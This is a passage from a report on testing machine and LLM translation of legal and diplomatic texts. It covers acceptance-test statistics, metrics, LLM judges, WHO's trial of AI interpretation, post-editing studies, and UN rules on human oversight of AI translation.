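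A strict rule also rejects some good systems. A system that mistranslates one duty in a thousand would fail a test of 300 duties 26% of the time. If the office checks 473 duties and allows one error, it can still rule out an error rate of 1%, and the good system fails only 8% of the time. Quality engineers call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. An office can choose acceptable levels for both before it decides how many duties to check.

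These calculations assume that errors are independent and evenly spread, but Lommel and colleagues warn that translation errors are neither. A system that misreads 应当 ("shall") in one article will probably misread it in others. Suppose 300 duties come from ten laws, 30 from each, and errors within a law have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.9, so the 300 duties are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and finding no errors rules out only error rates above about 4%. With three duties from each of a hundred laws, the divisor is 1.2 and the limit is about 1.2%. Testing a few duties from each of many documents is therefore much better than testing many duties from a few documents.

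Reviewers also miss errors. If they find only 61% of them, as the LLM in TermJudge did with wrong terms, a 1% limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6% once the missed errors are counted.

Most MQM tests are too small for this purpose. Lommel and colleagues cite research showing that a quality rating varies little only if the sample has more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. The English translation of China's contract law uses "shall" 152 times per 10,000 words, so a 3,400-word sample would contain about 52 uses. Even if all of them marked duties, finding no errors would rule out only error rates above about 6%. A test of 300 duties would need roughly 20,000 words of such text.

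### Automatic metrics

Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the words and short runs of words that a translation shares with a human reference translation. The example below counts only single words. The reference is "Developers shall report a serious incident to the Authority within 72 hours."

| Translation | Words in common with the reference | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Developers should report a serious incident to the Authority within 72 hours." | 11 of 12 | The duty becomes advice |
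| "Developers must report a serious incident to the Authority within 72 hours." | 11 of 12 | Same duty |
| "Within 72 hours, developers must notify the Authority of any serious incident." | 8 of 12 | Same duty |

The wrong translation gets the same mark as one correct version and a higher mark than the other.

COMET is a neural network that predicts the rating a person would give a translation. COMET's developers trained it on several kinds of human judgment, including MQM annotations, according to *CHORUS* (2026), a paper on AI tools for professional translators, so it can give credit for a good paraphrase. But few of those judgments came from people checking whether a translated sentence still imposes a duty, so COMET has had little chance to learn how much one modal verb matters.

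Comparisons with legal experts support this. Niklaus and colleagues measured how closely the metrics' ranking of Swiss legal translations matched the lawyers' ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. METEOR, which also compares words, and BERTScore, which compares meanings, both scored below 0.2. XCOMET, a newer version of COMET, reached 0.48. In An and colleagues' test on similar texts, COMET reached only 0.24.

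Metrics also have trouble with longer texts. XCOMET can process only 512 tokens at a time, which was too few for the Swiss court's press releases. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) built pairs of good and bad translations in which the error, such as an inconsistency, shows only across several sentences. It found that no current metric really measured document coherence, and that LLM scorers became unreliable beyond short passages. A metric will therefore probably not penalise a system for translating "operator" differently in different articles.

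Metric scores for different languages are not comparable. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations with controlled numbers of errors and found that they scored translations with the same number of errors differently depending on the language. A ministry that requires a score of 85 from both its French and its Arabic system may be holding them to different standards.

Metrics are more useful for comparing versions of one system on the same texts, especially when an institution wants its own established wording. Lorini, Vlaic and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, trained EuroLLM-22B, an open model, on European Parliament legislation and tested it from English into the other 23 official EU languages. Its BLEU score rose by 12.3 points, compared with 7.1 after training on general text, and it did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of that gain must come from learning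 the Parliament's usual phrases. This helps in EU law, where a new phrase for an old rule can look like a change in the law. The scores don't show how many legal duties the translations preserved, and for some languages BLEU and COMET ranked the systems differently.

### Back-translation

In back-translation, a program translates the output back into the source language, and the user compares the result with the original. Officials like this method because it doesn't require anyone who can read the target language. But it tests two translations at once, and the second can hide an error in the first. The result can therefore be misleading, as the German terms in the AI Act show.

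| English source | German translation | Literal back-translation | Apparent result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| operator | *Betreiber* | operator | Correct | Wrong, because *Betreiber* means "deployer" in the Act |
| operator | *Akteur* | actor | Wrong | Correct |
| deployer | *Betreiber* | operator | Wrong | Correct |

All three results are misleading, as they can be for 应 in a Chinese standard.

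Back-translation can still reveal a missing clause, a wrong number or a lost negative, provided the return translation is literal. The user should run the return translation in a new session of a different system, without access to the original, because an LLM that has the source text may simply reproduce it. Researchers also use round trips to measure how well translation preserves a particular quality, as when Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether small language models preserved the emotions in Reddit comments through five European languages and back. Such an overall measure does not show which direction of translation caused a loss. A clean back-translation should never count as a pass, and someone who reads the target language should check any difference it reveals.

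### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the source, the translation and instructions. It either gives a score directly or lists the errors, from which a program computes a score. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) describes GEMBA-MQM, one of the most widely used judges, which gives GPT models the MQM rules and three worked examples. A judge that lists errors has an advantage over COMET because a reviewer can check whether each error is real.

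Rating severity is again the weak point. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a contest entry that looks for translation errors with three separate prompts and rates each error from 1 to 4. Level 1 is a slight change of wording that does not affect clarity or intent, and level 2 is a change that leaves the message mostly clear. FACET counts both as minor. An LLM could easily rate the use of "should" for "shall" at either level. One of the prompts checks consistency, and FACET discards its level 1 findings because many of them are normal grammatical endings on a repeated term. If a regulation's translation used "shall" in one article and "should" in another, that error could be discarded too.

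To design a judge for legal translation, Niklaus and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models, prompts and sample judgments against their lawyers' scores. Judges that deducted points by the lawyers' own scheme had an average agreement with them of 0.42, compared with about 0.33 for judges that only gave a mark. Small models did as well as large ones. The reasoning models o1 and o1-mini barely agreed with the lawyers, or even ranked the translations in the opposite order. The final version, SwiLTra-Judge, averages scores from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, and reached an agreement of 0.53.

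That was the best result of any method tested, but only slightly better than XCOMET's 0.48, and each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.08. The comparison also left out the 8% of cases in which two lawyers' scores differed by 30 points or more, which may well include disputed serious errors. Disagreement between lawyers limits what any judge can achieve, and their agreement was only 0.56 for laws and 0.41 for summaries of judgments, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. SwiLTra-Judge also ranked the translation model MADLAD first on laws, although the lawyers ranked it last.

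The 2025 WMT contest showed a similar pattern on general text. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large LLMs were good at ranking whole systems, but simpler metrics with a human reference did better on individual passages, and finding the exact errors remained hard. In 2026, WMT made the detection of error-free passages a separate task. An office would want this ability most, because reviewers could then skip the passages that the program had cleared. Mistakes in this task would also be the most dangerous, because nobody would look at a wrongly cleared passage again.

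Several judges together can do better than one. Another study in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* used a jury of LLMs to decide whether a translation was publishable, which it defined as free of major and critical errors. A statistical method called logistic regression combined the jurors' verdicts. In its usual form, the method computes the probability that a text is publishable as

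P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁v₁ + … + bₖvₖ))

where *v₁* to *vₖ* are the verdicts and the *b*s are weights learned from translations that people have already judged. A juror that is often right gets a larger weight. The researchers tried three kinds of instructions in three subject areas and nine language pairs. In nearly every case the jury did at least as well as its best member. Instructions written specifically for publishability were better at avoiding false approvals, though the general ones were sometimes as good overall.

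Juries suit companies that publish large volumes of routine text, and a foreign ministry could use one to decide which working translations a person should read first. For legal text, the jury would need training examples in which a weakened duty counts as a major error. The judges may also miss the same errors. If each of three judges missed 39% of errors independently, all three would miss only 6%. But if they all relied heavily on modal verbs, as GPT-4o did in Park and colleagues' tests, they could all miss the same duty when a French text states it in the present tense.

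An office can test which errors a judge misses by adding some deliberately. It takes a few hundred good translations and changes one thing in half of them, such as a modal verb, a "not", an "only" or a hedge. It then counts how many of the changes the judge reports and how many of the unchanged translations it wrongly flags. For confidential drafts, the judge can run on the office's own computers. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters ranked translation systems about as well as much larger commercial models.

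### The World Health Organization's test

The best-documented acceptance test by an international organisation is of speech interpretation. In 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) tested whether AI could interpret at meetings with no budget for human interpreters, and WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* describes the method in detail. The interpretation team looked for a product that handled the whole interpreting job in all six official languages. One candidate, KUDO, did not reply, so the team tested Wordly, which an outside consultant had rated as the leading provider.

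The team chose 18 speeches from the World Health Assembly of May 2024, three in each of six languages, averaging under three minutes. It deliberately included strong accents, fast delivery, acronyms, figures, proper names and interruptions by the chair. Wordly interpreted each speech into the other five languages, which gave 90 interpretations. For 60 of them the team set the source language in advance, and for the other 30 Wordly had to identify it.

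Staff from WHO's language services, with two current or former teachers of interpreting, divided each speech into segments of one or two sentences and scored each segment 1, 0.5 or 0 for content. They ignored style and delivery unless these affected the meaning. The pass mark was 75%. Graders also recorded every "reputational risk", meaning an error that could expose a speaker to ridicule, cause a diplomatic problem or disrupt the meeting. A single such error disqualified an interpretation.

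Scores ranged from 5% to 83%, with an average of 46%. Only one interpretation reached the pass mark, an Australian speech from English into French. But all 90 interpretations, including that one, contained at least one reputational risk, so none passed under the disqualifying rule. There were 228 such risks in total, nine of them in a single interpretation. Interpretation into English averaged 51% and into Chinese 40%. The average was 48% when the team set the source language and 40% when Wordly had to identify it. WHO concluded that AI interpretation was not fit for meetings with outside participants. It allowed the tool only in internal meetings and recommended having staff present who understand the languages.

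Wordly turns speech into text, translates the text, and reads the translation aloud. Translating a written document involves only the second step, so many of the failures do not apply to it.

| Failure | Likely cause | Relevant to written text |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti became "Heidy" and Greece became "Chris" | Speech recognition | No |
| "Stratified health" in Chinese became "airplane health" | Probably speech recognition | No |
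| Some final sentences were missing because the output ran late, at times by more than 32 seconds | Live processing | No |
| Wordly interpreted the chair from English into English | Language identification | No, if the user sets the language |
| Wrong vowels in Arabic changed the meaning of words | Speech output | No |
| "Joy Bangla", a national slogan of Bangladesh, became the name of the chair | Translation | Yes |
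| A fall in maternal mortality "by about 70%" became a fall "to about 70%" | Probably translation | Yes |

WHO does not explain why "tiered" became "airplane", but the Chinese words, 分级 (*fēnjí*) and 飞机 (*fēijī*), sound much alike. The cause of some other errors is unclear, such as "hepatitis" in French becoming "Ebola" in Arabic. The graders did not score speech recognition and translation separately, so the 46% does not measure machine translation alone, and Wordly's score on written speeches cannot be worked out from it. The team also chose difficult speeches and did not grade human interpreters on them.

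Confusing "by" with "to" is the most important error for treaties. Cutting emissions by 70% leaves 30% of them, while cutting them to 70% leaves more than twice as much, and a program that compares only the numbers would not detect the mistake.

The test's design is a good model for testing written translation. WHO set the pass mark and the disqualifying errors itself, chose material likely to cause trouble, used real documents from its own meetings, and published the grades for every speech and language pair so that later tests can use them as a baseline. Its weaknesses are easy to avoid. For some language pairs, graders had to rely on an English translation of the original. People who knew no Chinese graded one Chinese speech only on whether the output made sense, so they could miss an error like "to about 70%".

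### Testing by use

Another approach is to test whether people or programs reach the same conclusions from the translation as from a reliable text. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested this for researchers who use machine translation to track conflicts. They took 11,326 sentences from UN Security Council documents in English, Arabic and Spanish, which people had already sorted by whether they described conflict or cooperation. They translated the sentences with DeepL, two Google Translate services and the open system OPUS. They then trained versions of ConfliBERT, a language model specialised in political conflict, to sort either the machine translations or the UN's own texts, and compared the results.

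ConfliBERT mostly did slightly better on the machine translations than on the UN text. In Arabic, for example, its score for recognising relevant sentences was 0.921 on the best machine translation and 0.910 on the UN text, where 1 is perfect. For recognising physical conflict in English, the scores were 0.908 and 0.890. In a few tasks it did as well or better on the UN text.

The machine translations had a smaller vocabulary than the UN texts and, in English and Arabic, fewer rare words. In a statistical analysis, rare words had the most influence on how confidently ConfliBERT chose the right category. Osorio and colleagues conclude that translation made the sentences simpler and therefore easier to sort, but removed specialised terms that might matter to an expert.

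DeepL or OPUS mostly scored highest on BLEU, COMET and two other standard metrics, but ConfliBERT rarely gave its best results on their translations. An office that chose by these metrics would often have missed the best system for this task, though the differences were small.

The study has limits as evidence about treaties. OPUS had trained on the same UN collection, and the other systems probably had too, so they may have done better than they would on new documents. The study did not test any general LLMs as translators. Above all, sorting sentences by topic needs little precision. "Parties should allow inspectors to enter" and "Parties shall allow inspectors to enter" are equally about cooperation. A translation can therefore pass a test based on one use and be unfit for another, so an office has to test translations on the questions it will use them to answer.

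An office that monitors foreign AI rules might ask who must report an incident, to whom, within how many hours, and what happens if no one does. One analyst answers from the machine translation, and a lawyer who reads the source language answers from the original. Twenty questions on each of ten laws give 200 comparisons. A difference in the answers shows that an error matters, which an MQM score cannot do. The method misses errors in clauses that no question covers, so it complements the count of duties.

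### A protocol to repeat at each update

The following test suits an office that uses translations for monitoring or negotiation. The office should run it before first relying on a system and again whenever the model, instructions or glossary changes.

1. Write down the use, the disqualifying errors and the pass mark. A reasonable rule for a negotiation aid is no commitment-changing error in 300 duties, or at most one in 473. For readability, a separate MQM score is enough.
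2. Collect texts that the system cannot have encountered in training, from at least a hundred documents if possible. Choose about three duties from each at random, in every language direction the office uses. Include several text types, because a system that translates statutes well may do badly with diplomatic notes.
3. Add a separate set of about 100 known traps, such as *müssen nicht*, "by" and "to" before percentages, 应 and 宜, "only", moved hedges, and defined terms with misleading everyday equivalents. Report the result separately, because a set of hard cases does not measure the ordinary error rate.
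4. Record the exact model version, instructions, glossary and settings. Translate the whole documents, as the office would in practice, and then check the chosen duties. With an LLM, translate everything three times, because identical requests can produce different output. Every run counts, so the office cannot simply keep the best.
5. Have two people who read both languages check each duty against the source, without knowing which system produced the translation. At five minutes a duty, 300 duties take each of them 25 hours. They settle their differences with a lawyer, using the written definitions.
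6. Run the test by use on ten of the documents.
7. If the office uses an LLM judge, test the judge with planted errors at the same time. An update can make a judge worse even if it makes the translations better.
8. After an update, compare the old and new versions duty by duty. Two systems can each make two errors in 300 duties and differ on all four, and the new errors are the ones that nobody in the office expects. Add every serious error found in daily work to the set of traps.

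An office should try out changes to its instructions on one set of texts and keep another for the final decision, rather than adjusting the instructions and retaking the same test until the system passes. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-duty test, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. Repeated attempts on the same duties are worse, because the instructions gradually become fitted to them. The office should also replace some of the final texts at each update, since anything published last year may be in the new model's training data.

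## Reviewing machine output: what human checkers catch and miss

An acceptance test measures how often a system mistranslates an obligation, but how many of those errors reach a minister or a court depends on the people who check the output. Correcting a machine translation is called post-editing. Correcting a colleague's translation is called revision, and much of the research on checking comes from studies of revision.

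Someone who translates from scratch must decide what a sentence means before writing it. A post-editor only has to judge whether a finished sentence is acceptable, and a fluent sentence usually seems to be. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security audits, summarises research showing that people who use automated aids make errors of commission, by following wrong advice, and errors of omission, by overlooking problems that the aid did not flag. A post-editor makes an error of commission by accepting "should" where the source text imposes a duty, and an error of omission by missing a wrong word that a quality-checking program did not highlight.

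### Time saved and overall quality

Two experiments compared post-editing with translation from scratch on English-to-Spanish legal texts. In one, Killman and Rodríguez-Castro's *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context* (2022), 26 translators worked both ways. Post-editing was faster and improved quality by a statistically significant margin under a professional association's marking scheme.

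The newer experiment, *Machine translation for language access in government settings*, compared an LLM, GPT-4, with DeepL and Google Translate. Twenty-seven professional translators translated government legal documents from scratch, post-edited machine versions and evaluated quality. These were "vital documents", the American term for papers that people need in order to use a public service or protect their rights. Software logged the translators' keystrokes to measure time and effort, and the quality scores came from an adapted version of MQM. GPT-4 scored higher than the other two systems. Post-editing took significantly less time than translating from scratch and produced similar overall quality.

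If post-edited machine translation matches human translation in overall quality, an agency with a backlog of forms has a good reason to use it. The match is weaker evidence for using it on a treaty, because texts of similar overall quality can contain different errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scoring, a translation that weakens one legal duty may lose no more points than one with five clumsy phrases.

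A better machine draft doesn't guarantee a better final text. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared three neural machine translation systems on translating English abstracts of language technology research into French. DeepL produced the best drafts, ahead of Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation. But after post-editing, the Systran texts averaged 89.7 out of 100 and the DeepL texts 84.5. Post-editors may check less carefully when a draft reads well, but the comparison covers only 24 texts and the difference could be due to chance.

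### Errors that reviewers miss

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers have to know where the errors are, and the surest way is to plant them. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors in biomedical abstracts and social media posts that the NMT model NLLB had translated from English into Italian and Dutch. Twenty-four professional translators, in four groups of six, post-edited the texts. One group saw plain text. The others saw suspect words highlighted, based on changes other professionals had made to the same drafts, the translation model's own uncertainty, or the quality program XCOMET. The table shows, for some of the errors, what share of each group corrected them.

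| Planted error | No highlights | Other professionals' changes | Model's uncertainty | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative removed | 50% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Verb reversed | 67% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Numbers swapped | 17% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Wrong term | 67% | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

Without help, professionals missed more than half of the planted errors. The individual rows are rough, since each is based on one sentence and a single translator shifts the result by 17 percentage points. Still, the negation row is worrying. The draft changed a finding of no significant differences into a finding of significant differences, and half of the unaided translators missed the error. Highlighting didn't help, perhaps because a program can't highlight a missing word. The missing *nicht* in the German AI Act was the same type of error.

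Highlights may also draw attention away from the text that isn't highlighted. When other translators marked the errors in a sample of the passages, they found 94 major errors in the raw output across the two languages. On average, 43 remained after unaided post-editing, 38 with highlights based on other professionals' changes, and about 60 with either kind of automatic highlight. Each group had only three translators per language, so differences between individuals could explain these results. Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the groups with highlights corrected more of the planted errors, so the translators' opinions are not a very reliable guide.

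The experiment had no group translating from scratch, and it could hardly have had one, because errors can only be planted in an existing translation. A fair comparison would count the serious errors in finished post-edited texts and in finished translations made from scratch. The two Spanish experiments compared overall quality, so they don't settle whether post-editors leave more serious errors than translators make on their own.

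For legal text, the most useful figures come from the revision of a human translation. In *The impact of specialised translator training and professional experience on legal translation* (Prieto Ramos and Guzmán, 2024), 44 translators who work for international institutions revised a poor Spanish translation of a 494-word English text on court procedure. The translation had 12 errors that any reviser ought to correct, nine of them legal, and participants missed 4.45 of the 12 on average. They did not know whether a person or a machine had produced the translation, and their guesses were mixed. The table shows the results for those with at least three years' experience in legal translation.

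| Training | Missed, of 12 errors | Missed, of the 9 legal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, with a legal specialisation | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Law degree | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Translation, without law | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Neither law nor translation | 6.0 | 4.2 |

The errors the last group missed were among the most serious. The Spanish translation used *magistrado*, normally a senior judge, for "magistrate", and *reclamación*, a general word for a claim, for a criminal complaint. Only one of the seven participants with neither kind of training, two of whom had less experience, caught these errors. The groups differed almost only on the legal errors. Nearly everyone missed at least one of two small punctuation mistakes, which matter much less.

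These rates show how much protection a review gives. Without review, a system that gets one duty in a hundred wrong has about a 37% chance of translating a hundred duties without error. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors, the chance becomes

(1 − 0.01 × *m*)¹⁰⁰

If a reviewer misses 56% of errors, as Sarti and colleagues' unaided translators did, the chance is 57%. If a reviewer misses 20%, as the best-trained group in the Spanish test did with legal errors, it is 82%. Two such reviewers working independently would raise it to 96%, but only if they missed different errors, and the punctuation result shows that some errors get past almost everyone. Neither rate comes from machine-translated legal text, so the true figures could be better or worse.

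### Automated post-editing

A program can also do the post-editing. In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) evaluated such a system at their employer, the translation company Welocalize. An LLM corrects a draft translation using the source sentence, style rules and similar sentences with approved translations. The full test covered 71,262 segments, mostly single sentences or shorter, translated from English into ten languages. Sixty professional translators judged a sample of 6,618 segments without knowing which system had produced each version.

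When the system used Google Translate's output as its draft, evaluators ranked its version first 57% of the time, against 44% for Google Translate alone, 41% for the same LLM translating directly and 38% for DeepL (ties were allowed). It also made the fewest major and critical errors. Some of its advantage over Google Translate and DeepL must come from the style rules and approved examples, which those two did not have.

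The company's usual set-up, which starts from translation memory where it can, did worse. It accounted for 21.7% of the major and critical errors, compared with 20.1% for raw Google Translate. The likely cause is partial matches, which translators call fuzzy matches. If the memory holds a sentence at least 75% similar to the new one, the program uses the old translation as its draft. Segments with such matches were 19% of the total but had 33% of the severe errors, about twice the rate of other segments. Nunziatini and Speroni tentatively suggest that the LLM preserves or amplifies the faults of a poor draft.

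Laws and resolutions often produce partial matches in translation memory. If an amendment cuts the deadline for reporting an AI incident from 72 hours to 24 and changes nothing else, the memory will return last year's translation, which a lawyer approved but which is now wrong. A reviewer who recognises the institution's wording has good reason to trust it. A simple precaution is to show the reviewer the old source sentence beside the new one, with the differences marked. For clauses that impose duties, it is safer to use the old translation only as a reference, not as the draft.

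The study included no legal texts, and its segments averaged only eight words. The closest material to regulatory text was on medical devices, where every system made severe errors more often than in any other subject. Even the best set-up averaged 0.22 severe errors per segment there, against 0.06 to 0.09 in other subjects. Automated post-editing can therefore produce a better draft, but a person still has to check it.

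### Four ways to review a translation

The table compares four arrangements for a regulation of 10,000 words with 150 duties. The time for full revision is based on the pace that Prieto Ramos and Guzmán recommended, at most 75 minutes for 494 words. The time for the targeted check assumes five minutes per duty.

| Arrangement | Finds | Tends to miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person compares the whole translation with the source | Errors of every kind, including omissions | A fifth or more of the legal errors, and more as the reviewer tires | 25 hours |
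| Targeted check of duties, terms and hedges | Changed duties, wrong defined terms, lost conditions | Anything not on the lists, such as a threshold in an annex | 12 to 13 hours for the duties alone |
| Comparison of two independent translations | Errors that only one version contains | Traps that catch both | About $1,200 if a person writes the second version, very little if a machine does, plus time to settle the differences |
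| Reading by a lawyer in the field | Wrong legal concepts, rules that make no sense | Plausible errors, such as "should" for "shall" | A few hours at a lawyer's rate |

Full bilingual revision is the standard for an authentic text, and reading only the translation is a poor substitute. In a study described in Mossop's *Empirical studies of revision* (2007), 14 professionals revised the same translations with and without the source. In the texts translated from English into French, they missed 727 necessary corrections with the source and 890 without it. Without it, they corrected 81 errors and introduced 89 new ones. In another study, students who did not see the source corrected almost 80% of the errors in older machine output, but the errors they left were typically the ones that would seriously mislead a reader.

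The quality of full revision also depends heavily on who does it and when. In an experiment that Mossop reviews, ten professional translators revised three texts, one of them legal, and four made the legal text worse. Those who revised it first improved it, while those who revised it last made it worse. An office can allow for this by starting with the clauses that impose duties and by splitting a long regulation over several days. In the 1980s, the head of the English translation service at the Council of the European Communities checked 200 decisions by each of twelve revisers. The best reviser had left one substantive error and the worst had left sixteen.

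A targeted check costs about half as much and suits a translation used as a negotiation aid. The reviewer compares the duties row by row, then the defined terms, then the hedges and exceptions. The results with highlights suggest that people who look hard at marked places may look less hard at the rest, so an office that uses this method should label the rest of the translation as unchecked.

Comparing two independent translations works differently because the reviewer does not start from a single finished sentence. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. A reviewer can apply this to a few important clauses with little extra work by using the source alone to write down who must do what, and under which conditions, before opening the machine's version. Asking the LLM to explain its choice is less reliable. Explanations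 can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation is easier to check if it quotes the source words and the definition than if it gives only general reasoning.

Using two machine translations is much cheaper, but both systems can make the same mistake, such as translating "operator" as *Betreiber*. Reviewers can leave clauses on which the two agree until later, but should still check them.

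A lawyer who knows the subject can catch errors that a good linguist would accept. A state aid specialist, for example, might well have noticed the reversed exemption in the Romanian regulation without checking another language version. Minder and colleagues found a similar advantage for subject experts. Sixteen language technology researchers, who mostly edited translations of their own papers, corrected 72% of the machine's errors and left 68 untouched, while four translators and linguists corrected 54% and left 131 untouched.

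The researchers had the great advantage of knowing what they had meant, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. They were also less faithful to the source, with more omissions and overly literal passages. In the Spanish test, experienced translators with law degrees made an average of 18 unnecessary changes each, more than any other group. In a treaty, someone has to check every unnecessary change. The lawyer should therefore raise questions, and a linguist with the source text should decide on the wording.

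Many lawyers have no linguist to ask. Girard, Pomerleau and Lehoux-Jobin, of McGill University, surveyed legal professionals in Canada on how they use AI to draft, revise and translate legal texts. They concluded that human expertise has to stay at the centre of any responsible use, especially when the users are not translators. Kourouni and O'Shea (2025) studied lawyers' use of machine translation and awareness of its risks in *On the adoption and integration of machine translation by lawyers in Greece*. Canadian lawyers are better placed than most because federal statutes are authentic in both English and French, so they can compare a translation with the official version. A lawyer who translates a foreign regulator's letter has no official version to compare, and is often both the only user of the translation and its only checker.

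### When the human check is only nominal

An office can require a person to approve each translation (a "human in the loop") and still get no real check, probably most often because the reviewer lacks time. Prieto Ramos and Guzmán discarded the work of three more participants, who had spent less than half the recommended time and made fewer than a third of the average number of corrections. In a ministry, those three texts would have been approved like the others.

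Low rates can force reviewers to work that fast. At the four cents a word that Xuan and Kit assumed for human editing, a reviewer would earn about $20 for the 494-word text. A reviewer who needs to earn $50 an hour could spend 24 minutes on it, about a third of the recommended maximum. An ordinary text has fewer errors, though, and takes less time to review.

A reviewer who can't read the source is in the same position as the revisers who introduced more errors than they corrected. They can polish the text and may notice a contradiction, but they can't confirm that a duty in the source is still a duty in the translation. The approval form should therefore record whether the reviewer compared the translation with the source, and for which clauses.

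Reviewers also need the authority to reject a draft. At the Canadian Parliament, machine translation is optional, and translators can ignore its output and work from scratch (Leal-Wyss, Lothian and colleagues, 2026, *All those in favour will please say yea*). A post-editor with a fixed fee and a deadline that evening has no such choice in practice. A written rule helps. For example, it could require a new translation of the whole text if the first fifty duties contain two errors that change what a party has committed to.

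An office can test its reviews as it would test an LLM judge, by planting errors in some of the drafts. The reviewers should have agreed to the practice in general, and the office should keep a list of the planted errors so that someone can remove any that remain before the text leaves the office. Twenty planted errors are enough to tell a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 40%.

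## Setting rules for AI translation in diplomacy

Reviewers can reject a bad draft only if their institution gives them the time and authority. Several institutions now have written rules on AI translation. Most of these rules require human oversight without defining it. The United Nations is asking for that oversight while it cuts about a fifth of its posts.

### What the United Nations requires

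The UN General Assembly passes a resolution every year on how the organisation should run its meetings and documents. It adopted the latest, resolution 80/234, without a vote on 30 December 2025. Paragraph 42 of this resolution, *Pattern of conferences* (2025), encourages the department in charge of conferences to keep exploring AI, provided that there is enough human oversight and proper quality control. It also notes AI's risks and benefits and describes the role of the language services as irreplaceable. Paragraph 43 requires all technology projects, including trials, to respect the equality of the six official languages, so that the quality and range of services stay the same or improve.

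The resolution therefore makes AI optional but requires equal treatment of the languages. It does not define how much oversight is enough or list the errors that would make a translation unacceptable. The Assembly did ask the Secretary-General to report at its next session on eLUNa, the UN's own translation tool, with an analysis of costs and benefits and an account of quality control. That report could supply some of the missing detail.

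A reader can easily misjudge whether the condition on quality has changed. The UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2024 has nearly the same two paragraphs as resolution 80/234. The 2024 English text refers to "preserving and enhancing" the quality of services, while the Russian text of resolution 80/234 has *сохранялись или же повышались*, "preserved or improved". A tool that only kept quality at its present level would meet the Russian condition but not the English one, so someone comparing these two texts might report that the Assembly had relaxed its standard. But the 2024 English text also has "preserving or enhancing" a few paragraphs later, about working methods in general, so the drafters may have meant nothing by the choice. To find out whether the rule changed, a reader has to compare both years in the same language.

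In September 2026 the Assembly adopted another resolution, on multilingualism (A/80/L.114), again without a vote. Introducing it, Andorra's representative said that it encourages the Secretary-General to use new technologies, including machine translation and AI drafting tools. By this account, the Assembly has moved from exploring AI to encouraging its use. The United Nations' *General Assembly*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, gives the condition as "under appropriate human oversight and with appropriate quality control when that is necessary". The last words could mean that staff should use the tools only when necessary, or that they need to check the output only when necessary. The second reading would let the Secretariat publish unchecked translations. The transcript is not an official record, so the wording needs to be checked against the resolution itself.

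The negotiators also cut the text from 92 paragraphs to 41 and got written confirmation that it would not affect the budget. Existing staff will therefore have to do any extra oversight.

### Fewer people and more output

There are now fewer staff to provide it. In May, the Secretary-General told the Assembly of a 21% reduction in Secretariat posts for the year (United Nations, 2026). Lack of money was a major reason. The Secretary-General's revised budget for 2026 was $577 million, or 15.1%, below the 2025 figure, according to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*.

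On 24 November 2026, journalists asked the Secretary-General's spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, about AI and jobs. According to *Artificial Intelligence at the UN* (Deen, 2026), he said the UN uses AI in translation, "but always, always with a human in the loop", and aims to make staff more efficient, not to eliminate jobs. He mentioned the UN's staff cut of about 20% and agreed that technology in general has eliminated posts, but did not attribute the cut to AI.

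Abdellaoui, who revises translations at the UN in Geneva and represents staff there, argues in *Artificial Intelligence at UN* (2026) that AI can displace jobs without any dismissals. In this account, posts stay empty when translators retire, and the remaining staff take on the extra work because managers assume that technology will make up for the lost posts. The conference department has raised its productivity standards partly on that assumption. A translator who approves more and more machine text to tighter deadlines is not really overseeing it, yet takes the blame for a system that other people control.

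A staff representative has a stake in this argument, and the article gives no figures for the new standards or the empty posts. But a December 2025 Assembly resolution supports part of it. The resolution expressed concern that the UN's cash shortage was affecting recruitment in all six language services, and asked the Secretary-General to fill the vacancies faster. If a service loses a fifth of its people and the amount of text stays the same, each remaining person has 25% more to do. The 21% cut covers the whole Secretariat, though, so the language services may have lost more or less than that.

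The UN could settle much of the argument by publishing its daily targets for checking machine drafts. A reviser who did nothing else for seven hours would get through about 2,800 words at the pace Prieto Ramos and Guzmán recommended for revising a poor legal translation. Routine documents and better drafts need less time. But if the target for legal texts is far above 2,800 words, a human reviser would be checking the draft without enough time to compare every sentence with the source.

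The heads of the UN's agencies recently endorsed a non-binding framework for policies on AI in language services. According to Abdellaoui, it encourages managers to consult staff and acknowledges a risk of "de-professionalization of the workforce", but guarantees nothing on staffing, recruitment or workload. Abdellaoui wants independently verified productivity standards for each language and a right to reject unreliable output without retaliation. Beyond their value in labour relations, both would give "human oversight" a meaning that an auditor could check.

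### Rules at other institutions

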